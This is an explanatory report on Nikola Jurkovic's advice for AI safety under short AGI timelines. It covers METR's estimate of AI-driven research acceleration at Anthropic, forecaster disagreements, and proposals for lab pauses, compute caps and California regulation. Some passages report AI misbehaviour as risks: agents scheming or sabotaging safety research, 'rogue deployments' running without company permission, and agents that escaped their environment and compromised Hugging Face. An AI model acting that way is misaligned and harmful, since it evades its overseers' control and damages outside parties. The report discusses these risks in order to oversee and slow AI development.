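# Nikola Jurkovic on what an AI safety plan for short timelines should contain

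## How soon does Jurkovic expect AGI, and why?

Nikola Jurkovic is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become. He has written two posts about what people in AI safety should do if human-level AI is close, both on LessWrong, a web forum where many of them publish their thinking. The first is *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, and the second is *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, from 13 November 2026. Both posts are mainly advice that depends on his forecast of how soon AGI will arrive.

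Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Jurkovic uses the term for an AI system that can perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022, meaning work people could do entirely through a computer. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. Forecasters usually state it as a median date, so someone whose median for AGI is the end of 2027 thinks it is as likely to arrive after that date as before it.

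Jurkovic doesn't think the choice of definition matters much. Once AI systems can do the work of AI research (research automation), he expects them to meet basically every definition of AGI soon after, barring a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe. An AI company's progress depends on people who write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. If models can do those jobs, the company can run a great many copies of them to build better models, which are then better researchers. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and if it speeds up sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion. One reader objected under the first post that skill at remote software jobs is weak evidence of skill at AI research, much of which involves low-level code that models still got wrong. That may be true, but Jurkovic is arguing that AI able to automate research would soon be able to do other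 work, not that AI able to do other work could automate research.

### The 2024 story and how it fared

In the first post, Jurkovic took a median AGI date of the end of 2027 as given and said he would not spend time arguing for it. He instead described how such a world would unfold, with dates that readers could check later.

By the end of June 2025, the best score on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software, would be around 85%. On RE-bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, models would beat the 70th-percentile score of humans given eight hours. By the end of 2025, AI assistants would competently do most real-world software tasks that take a person two hours, and by the end of 2026 they would manage tasks that take several days. By then, staff at the leading companies would be thoroughly alarmed, and the US government would lock the companies down.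 From 2027, AI agents would make up most of a company's workforce, weighted by quality, and the remaining humans would mostly answer questions when groups of agents got stuck. AGI would arrive at the end of 2027, and by the end of 2028 humans would have nothing left to add to the technical work.

In a later review comment under the post, Jurkovic wrote that his mid-2025 predictions were slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified (the human-checked version of SWE-bench) and OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer. He said he had also overestimated public attention and performance on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but that his 2025 predictions had held up "pretty well" overall.

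The two-hour prediction is harder to score. METR rates models by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds about half the time. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, gives a time horizon of about three hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of January 2026. A model that finishes half of five-hour tasks presumably finishes well over half of two-hour ones, so the prediction came true on METR's tasks. But Jurkovic had written "real-world" tasks, and in February 2026 he noted that the gains in capability had sped up AI progress and adoption less than he had expected.

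The story was, if anything, too cautious about multi-day coding. Understanding AI reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is more than a working day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A program can easily check the results of these tasks, and it's much less clear how far the same models get on long projects where nobody can write such a check.

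The government lockdown has not happened, but parts of what the story describes for 2027 are already visible. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. By its count, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

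### From 2027 to 2029 and back

On 12 February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to the first post saying that his median estimate for AGI was now the end of 2029. He explained that his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that the real-world effects had been smaller than he had thought.

Like Jurkovic, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found 2025 slower than the fast scenarios. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but found that they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run. He judged this somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster".

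Other forecasters were already moving back towards earlier dates in the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. Its forecasters track the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that point had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had shortened only slightly further.

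In his second note, dated 17 November 2026, Jurkovic again put his median for AGI at around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. On the same assumption, he put his median for superintelligence at "perhaps" early 2028. The two dates are only a few months apart, as his view of research automation implies.

The assumption about slowdowns makes his forecasts awkward to compare over time. When a reader of the first post asked for his median date for superintelligence, Jurkovic answered mid-2029, and said the date was that late largely because of treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. The early-2028 figure leaves deliberate slowdowns out, so some of the apparent change is a change of question. (The reader proposed a bet on mid-2029. Jurkovic passed, since he doubted that money and agreements would still mean much after superintelligence.)

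### METR's study of Anthropic

Jurkovic attributes his return to a 2027 forecast mainly to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report that his employer, METR, published on 5 November 2026. METR sent staff into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

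METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It said the uncertainty was high and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

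*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's doubled pace. The doubling would matter less for Jurkovic's argument if it came from buying more computers. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI, and that other factors likely played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

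The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate is also limited to "well-specified tasks", a qualification that retellings tend to omit. The wire story in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reports without this qualification that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

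Outsiders also can't check the finding that would matter most for an intelligence explosion, which is that nothing obvious stands in its way. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. He also takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than its public one.

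In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

To turn METR's measured speed-up into a date for superintelligence, Jurkovic borrows an extrapolation from Greenblatt, who compared it with the speed-up in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI speeds up research by this much around March 2027. Anthropic seems to have reached that speed-up by the autumn of 2026, so reality is some months ahead of a scenario that most readers had considered extreme. If events kept to the scenario's schedule from there, superintelligence would come well before the end of 2027. Jurkovic's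 own median is later. He says that even after allowing for errors in the report and uncertainty about how fast an intelligence explosion would go, he finds METR's report substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who made the scenario, did the comparison in more detail. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimates that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Rough arithmetic also gives 1.7, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. They also estimated when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The date they give for this milestone, which they call a "superhuman AI researcher", depends on the method they use.

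| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Reports by staff of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each added point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

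The dates are close together, but they aren't independent, since several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data. Only the full model includes the feedback from automation to faster research, and its earlier forecast was far below the current estimate. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive settings gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and could not settle on an explanation. The model could have predicted progress that was too slow, or the measurement could be too high, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR is in a good position to tell which.

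The result also depends on which figure is used. If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is more accurate, and 80% of the gain still comes from AI, AI's contribution is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so there would be hardly any surprise to extrapolate from.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The shift to reasoning models mostly happened during METR's baseline period, so it can't explain the doubling since October 2025. But it does show that one good idea can speed up progress without a feedback loop, and that kind of acceleration need not continue.

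The weakest step, to my reading of the argument's structure, is the use of the scenario as a clock.

*AI 2027* is one imagined scenario, and matching it at one point doesn't mean that later events will match it too. Later progress depends on whether each gain in research ability keeps leading to another of similar size, which we can't tell from a speed measured today.

### Forecasters who disagree

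Even so, the report influenced many people. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is close to Jurkovic's even odds on AGI by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He is also puzzled that the report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same pace. He adds that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can shift the dates by a lot.

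Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is much further from Jurkovic's view. In a debate with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's summary of the exchange in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

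The two debaters nevertheless agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that society needs a plan whichever is right. Even a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2029, though a long way from Jurkovic's median, is far too high to ignore.

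## What does he ask of AI companies and safety researchers?

In Jurkovic's 2024 scenario, AI agents take over most of the work from 2027. He therefore thought the main priority before then was to work out very quickly how to delegate research to them safely, and he did not think the companies were ready.

### What companies lacked in 2024

Above all, the companies had no sensible plan for handing research over to AI agents. When people do the research, a bad direction wastes months, and colleagues have time to object. Thousands of agents could follow the same bad direction much further before anyone noticed, and fewer people would understand the work well enough to object. Jurkovic worried in particular about whoever first scopes out the research. If that person is fundamentally confused about AI safety, the project might be doomed even if the agents are aligned. For the same reason, he wanted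 companies to have a default alignment agenda, a list of the research areas they would assign to their agents, but none had published one.

He also wanted companies to commit in advance to a share of compute for safety. Once agents do the research, a company's computing power determines how many of them it can run, so dividing up compute is much like dividing up staff. Jurkovic compares a company that gives safety 0.1% of its compute with one that gives it 25%. If both have the same total, the second has 250 times as much compute for safety work. A company that hasn't committed to a share beforehand will have to choose one in the middle of a race, when giving chips to safety means falling behind.

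The companies' safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as models become more dangerous, were unclear about the security levels SL-4 and SL-5. These are the top two levels on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, and they concern attacks by the most capable states. Jurkovic worried that this vagueness left companies room to cut corners just when progress became fastest. He also thought companies needed to be able to stop states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights of a model that can do AI research can use it as a research workforce, and may be less careful with it than the company was.

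Finally, he thought too little was known about control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. A company would need a way to tell whether its agents were scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). If it couldn't make an adequate case that they were safe, it would need a way to pause and to persuade others to pause. This was one item on a long list in 2024, but by 2026 it had become most of his advice.

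### Who should do what

The first post also has career advice. Jurkovic compiled it from workshops with around 50 participants, though he said the thoughts were mostly his own. His list of important players includes company leaders, safety researchers, the US government, trailing AI companies and bad actors. He left out "the AI safety community" because he thought outsiders without much money, standing or expertise would have little leverage.

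Jurkovic told readers to join the few places that would have leverage, and to work out what they still needed to get hired there. He said people doing research elsewhere should multiply its importance by the probability that a company will use it. A project that is twice as important as another but has a tenth of the chance of being used is therefore worth a fifth as much. As a rule of thumb, he suggested asking whether the company's staff would share the work on their Slack. He expected even this influence to fade once the government took over supervision and research required a security clearance. To help them qualify for a clearance, he advised readers to avoid drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts.

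He recommended planning year by year and cutting out intermediate steps. For example, he said that someone planning to spend a year at an irrelevant machine learning company to gain credentials should consider applying to an AGI company now. He also told readers that only things that must happen before AGI matter, since "AGI can do the rest". That holds only if the AGI does what people want, which makes alignment and the handover more urgent and nearly everything else less urgent. If AGI turns out to be far off, applying early does little harm, but abandoning a degree may do a lot. Jurkovic's own median forecast for AGI moved by two years and back after he gave the advice.

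One reader asked why Jurkovic thought individuals could still make a difference. If AGI was that close, surely the outcome was already settled, or one person could shift it by at most 0.1%, which the reader considered meaningless when the question is extinction or survival. Jurkovic replied that the outcome wasn't settled. He said many research areas could benefit from more effort, policy could absorb many more people, and advocacy was only starting. He granted that short timelines might make the problem less tractable, meaning extra effort achieves less, but said they also make it more neglected, because each new person adds a larger fraction to the total effort.

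The reader's second point is weaker than it looks. Lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be meaningful, because it would save about eight million people in expectation. Jurkovic's reply also has a gap, because it works only if neglectedness rises by more than tractability falls. A person can be a large part of an effort that is too late to achieve anything. The reply is also in slight tension with his view that outsiders have hardly any leverage, unless the new people become insiders.

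By late 2026 Jurkovic was giving outsiders a larger role. He now expects days or weeks when a small number of people decide whether the main US companies slow down, and he thinks a few people advocating a concrete proposal, inside or outside those companies, could have immense influence. He also advises people to spend 2027 and 2028 in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington and treat it as a work trip that lasts a few years. He exempts people who think they will very probably die within the year and would rather spend the time with those they love.

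### The argument for acting within a year

The second post contains a much narrower argument about what to work on. Jurkovic reasons roughly as follows:

1. Without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably automate and accelerate much of AI research in 2027, and superintelligence could follow by early 2028.
2. The leading company may fail to solve alignment during the intelligence explosion.
3. In a substantial share of the cases where it fails, avoiding catastrophe requires aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months.
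4. People should therefore work on things that could bring about such a slowdown in that time. Most nontechnical people in AI safety, in his opinion, are not doing so.

Counting from the date of the post, the window runs from May to November 2027.

The first step rests on the forecasts that followed METR's report on Anthropic, which several well-informed people share. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, seems more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot. If Christiano is right, a slowdown at the end of Jurkovic's window could come too late. Others, such as Erdil, think the first step is probably false.

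The second step is easier to defend, at least as a description of the present. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". The companies hope that AI will also speed up safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls their plans for this nebulous and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with such help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

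The argument depends mostly on the third step, in which Jurkovic claims only that a slowdown is necessary in a "substantial share" of the bad cases. But a necessary slowdown may still be too short. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute used to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

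This complicates the fourth step. If Jurkovic's readers get their slowdown, work that pays off in 2028 or 2029 becomes valuable again because there will be time to use it, and someone will need to have prepared the more durable policy by then. Later work also keeps its value if AGI is further away, which Jurkovic gives about even odds. His advice makes most sense as a claim about where an extra person is most useful today, and it would be a bad rule if everyone followed it.

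### Slowing down without government

Jurkovic uses "lab advocacy" to mean work aimed at getting AI companies to pace or pause within the window without government involvement. He ranks it among the most promising options for nontechnical people, along with lobbying in California and, after a serious enough incident, in Washington. A company can change its training plans much faster than a legislature can pass a law, which matters if the deadline is May.

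Competition is the main obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Their appeal to the government suggests that many of the people closest to the decision doubt their employers will slow down by themselves.

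Company leaders are at least partly receptive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. But Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of the essay's three steps was a commitment. Anthropic promised to let outside reviewers work inside the company, which is a much smaller concession than agreeing to slow down. The other two steps were requests to everyone else.

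Advocates also disagree about what to ask for. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to campaigns that focus mainly on getting a company to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical difference is smaller than it may appear. Mowshowitz himself thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop too.

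Irving (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. One leading company would announce that it has stopped capability research, or at least its frontier training runs. It would define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and move staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If nobody else paused, it would start training again. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause under certain conditions, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies don't usually do.

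Irving's version limits what a company can lose, which makes it a more realistic request than an open-ended halt. But competitors who know that the pause will end if nobody joins have a reason to wait. They would probably join only under some other pressure, such as from their own staff.

### Measuring progress and looking inside

Jurkovic thinks two kinds of technical work by outsiders are especially promising. One is laying the foundations for a pause by measuring AI progress, research automation and how companies use their compute. The other is gathering evidence of risk through embedded assessments. He asks people inside the companies to give these outsiders as much access and staff time as they need.

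A slowdown agreement needs measurement because each company will want to know whether the others are keeping to it. Progress is hard to measure directly. METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that it would be hard to use a similar one to check whether a company had kept a promise to go half as fast. Compute should be easier to count. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose what they use it for and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Their example is an invented company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities.

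| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Outsiders could use the same disclosures to check the safety commitments that Jurkovic wanted in 2024. But compute shares don't measure how much a company gets out of each chip. If automated researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, a company could stay under its cap and still speed up, so the other two measurements are still needed.

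In an embedded assessment, outsiders study a company with nearly the same access as its staff. At Anthropic, according to Vonk, this means a desk, an access badge and a laptop. Jurkovic wants such teams to investigate incidents, misalignment, loss of control and covert capabilities (abilities that a model has but doesn't reveal). He thinks they are quite likely to find something serious. He gave a 30% chance that, by 1 July 2027, someone would catch AI agents substantially sabotaging safety research at an AI company or trying to set up a later takeover.

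METR, his employer, already does this sort of work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used non-public information to assess whether "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission, were possible at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them robust against serious efforts to shut them down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

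A conclusion like that depends on how a company monitors its own agents, so ordinary testing of a finished model could hardly support it. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that its broad and deep access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at release. By then, staff may have been using the model internally for a while.

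Jurkovic is therefore recommending much the same work his employer does. He may well have joined METR because he thinks this work matters, but the overlap is relevant to how much weight his ranking deserves. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study also show a limit of the approach, since rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to trust the assessor about a good deal they couldn't check themselves.

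Jurkovic thinks a US pause is mostly achievable with outside evaluators who have the kinds of access that companies have already granted to someone. More elaborate tools, such as ways to verify that a chip is only running existing models and not training new ones, matter most for extending the pause to the rest of the world.

He still wants some people to work on alignment and control, focusing on the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence comes soon anyway. This work includes efforts inside companies to make them more willing to use compute for safety or accept slower progress. One example is keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, readable enough for people to monitor. His emphasis has changed a lot since 2024, when making the handover safe was the main priority and pausing was the fallback.

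### Practising a pause

Jurkovic wants AI companies to practice pausing, and titled one of his posts *We urgently need to practice before we can pause*. He describes pausing and pacing as "a hazy set of actions, all of which can be practiced", most of which become easier once there is a precedent. Companies could begin with small steps that are worth taking anyway, and learn how to prove to each other and to the rest of the world that they have taken them. He disagrees with people who think the world can pause only once. If they were right, it would make sense to save the pause until AI is very capable, when the danger is clearest and the best models can help most with safety research.

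OpenAI has already had some unplanned practice at pausing. In the summer of 2026, its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier model development. So a leading company can stop some of this work at short notice when it has a strong enough reason. Jurkovic's proposal also involves proving to competitors that the work has stopped, which is harder and which a company doesn't learn by pausing alone.

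People less keen on a pause also see the need to prepare. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but he expects some attempt at pacing soon. He complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and argues that policymakers will adopt a flawed version later unless people work out the mechanisms now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that until the Hugging Face hack he would have called a forced slowdown premature, partly because the tools for it were not good. He still wanted preparations to begin so that the option would exist.

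A rehearsal can mislead if the real situation is very different. A company loses little by stopping one training run for a week, so doing that doesn't show whether it would give up its lead for a year. But without a rehearsal, companies may have to improvise. Jurkovic expects further incidents to bring sudden waves of pressure on the companies, which could do good or harm depending on what people ask for at the time. He put a 50% chance on another incident like the one at Hugging Face happening by 1 July 2027.

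## What does he want governments to do?

In 2024 Jurkovic expected the US government to act without much prompting. In his scenario, officials realise that AI will be decisive for national power, and in late 2026 they lock down the AI companies with oversight so strict it borders on nationalisation. Research continues at a similar speed because the country is racing other nuclear powers. His advice on government in the first post was therefore mostly about making a lockdown go well. By November 2026 he wanted governments to slow AI development, and he was looking first to California.

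### Getting ready for a lockdown

Jurkovic thought that at some point in 2025 or 2026 politicians would badly want to lock down AI companies, and that if nobody had a good plan ready by then, people without the right expertise would write a worse one. He wanted experts to draw up default plans beforehand and to be well known to the people in power, who would otherwise appoint someone else to lead the project. He suggested that anyone hoping to advise a decision-maker ask whether that person would think to call them first.

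Jurkovic also worried that a government that took over an AI company could push out its safety researchers, and that the people left might not know how to make the models safe. He thought that who stayed would depend largely on how sympathetic the company's leaders and other researchers were to safety. Safety staff could build that sympathy in advance by making sure their colleagues understood their concerns.

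If the government stepped in only after AGI, when everything inside the project was already changing fast, the confusion could lead to bad decisions. In Jurkovic's scenario, the lockdown comes about a year before AGI.

He also wanted a way to survive the international tension he expected as countries approached AGI. AGI could upset the military balance and perhaps give one country a decisive advantage. Jurkovic put the probability of nuclear war over the following ten years at around 15%, mostly because of this tension. He said it was important to find ways to avoid such a war, but he didn't propose any. A rival government would have good reason to fear a well-run national AI project, so success with the rest of his list could make war harder to avoid.

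### What Washington has done

In the comments under the first post, Jurkovic guessed that the government would be very willing to get involved once AI was a major national security matter and there were convincing demonstrations of this. By September 2026, AI agents had hacked other companies, and the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation. President Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Jurkovic had expected rivalry with other countries to make the government take control of the companies, but Trump treats that rivalry as a reason not to restrict them.

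There have been some smaller steps, though none amounts to a lockdown or slows anybody down yet. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a group called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set a federal minimum that state laws could exceed. The updated bill has a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

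So it isn't surprising that some people in AI safety have given up on policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, a briefing from the AI newsletter Transformer, call this defeatist and premature. They wrote on 20 November, two days after California published sweeping proposals for regulating AI. Jurkovic's view falls somewhere between these two, since he still sees a chance for policy in California.

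### Can California act in time?

Jurkovic wants California to pass a law or issue an executive order that imposes aggressive pacing or a pause within his window of 6 to 12 months. The state is a natural place to try because it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, by the count in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and its government already wants to regulate them.

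Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, relays Jurkovic's estimate that only about 15 full-time workers cover AI safety in California legislation. If that's right, one more would increase that workforce by almost 7%. Moses could name just two organisations that focus on catastrophic risk and actively shape state policy, Encode AI and Fathom, but was sure there were more. The estimate presumably excludes the state's own officials, who wrote the November proposals with help from outside experts.

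California's existing AI laws mostly produce information. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. They say the state still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. But as Moses points out, neither law requires companies to be audited.

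Timing is a serious problem for any new law. A California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would start in January 2028. Jurkovic's window ends in November 2027, and his median date for superintelligence is a few months later. A bill with an urgency clause can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote. Moses also lists the budget, the governor's emergency powers and an executive order as quick routes.

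The governor can sign an executive order without asking the legislature, which makes it look like the easiest option, but the order Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, N-9-26, only instructs state agencies. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency must also publish criteria for approving independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the groundwork for the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

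Newsom asked for advice on four changes in particular:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the companies, where they would carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and checking regularly that it works
- adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report

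Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly. In September Newsom was only asking whether such a requirement was feasible. A governor could order companies to pause only if an existing law gave the office that power. Emergency powers might be enough, but the companies could argue in court that there was no emergency yet.

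The recommendations came out on 18 November and go further than the questions Newsom had asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

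Of these, the cap is closest to what Jurkovic wants, though a lot depends on what it covers. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace with people still directing the research. A law that defined recursive self-improvement the governor's way might not cover that kind of acceleration. A cap on the computing power companies may give to automated research would affect them much sooner.

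Many supporters noticed how much remains undecided. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions to the proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was surprised and pleased by what he read as a ban on recursive self-improvement, but noted that the legislature still has to decide who selects and pays the auditors. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, asked Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use the powers he already has. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include the cap, and he said only that he would go further where the evidence required it.

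A slowdown by November 2027 is therefore possible, but the legislature would have to pass an urgency bill, probably by the summer, and the bill would have to keep the cap. Someone would then still have to decide to use the state's new power to slow companies down. Emergency shutdown powers are more likely, and Moses expects some version of them to pass even without more advocacy. But a power to switch off a dangerous model doesn't by itself slow down the training of the next one. A commenter under Moses's post made a similar point about safety requirements, which they expected to act more as a speed bump than as a real delay.

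### Would the companies leave?

A reader objected to Jurkovic that if California imposed an aggressive pause, AI companies that opposed it could avoid it by moving their headquarters and staff to another state and refusing to serve customers in California.

Jurkovic replied that this would hurt them severely. A company that suddenly couldn't have employees do AI research in California would probably lose months of progress, and many of its people would quit. Withdrawing its products would cut off a substantial share of its customers and could be a public relations disaster.

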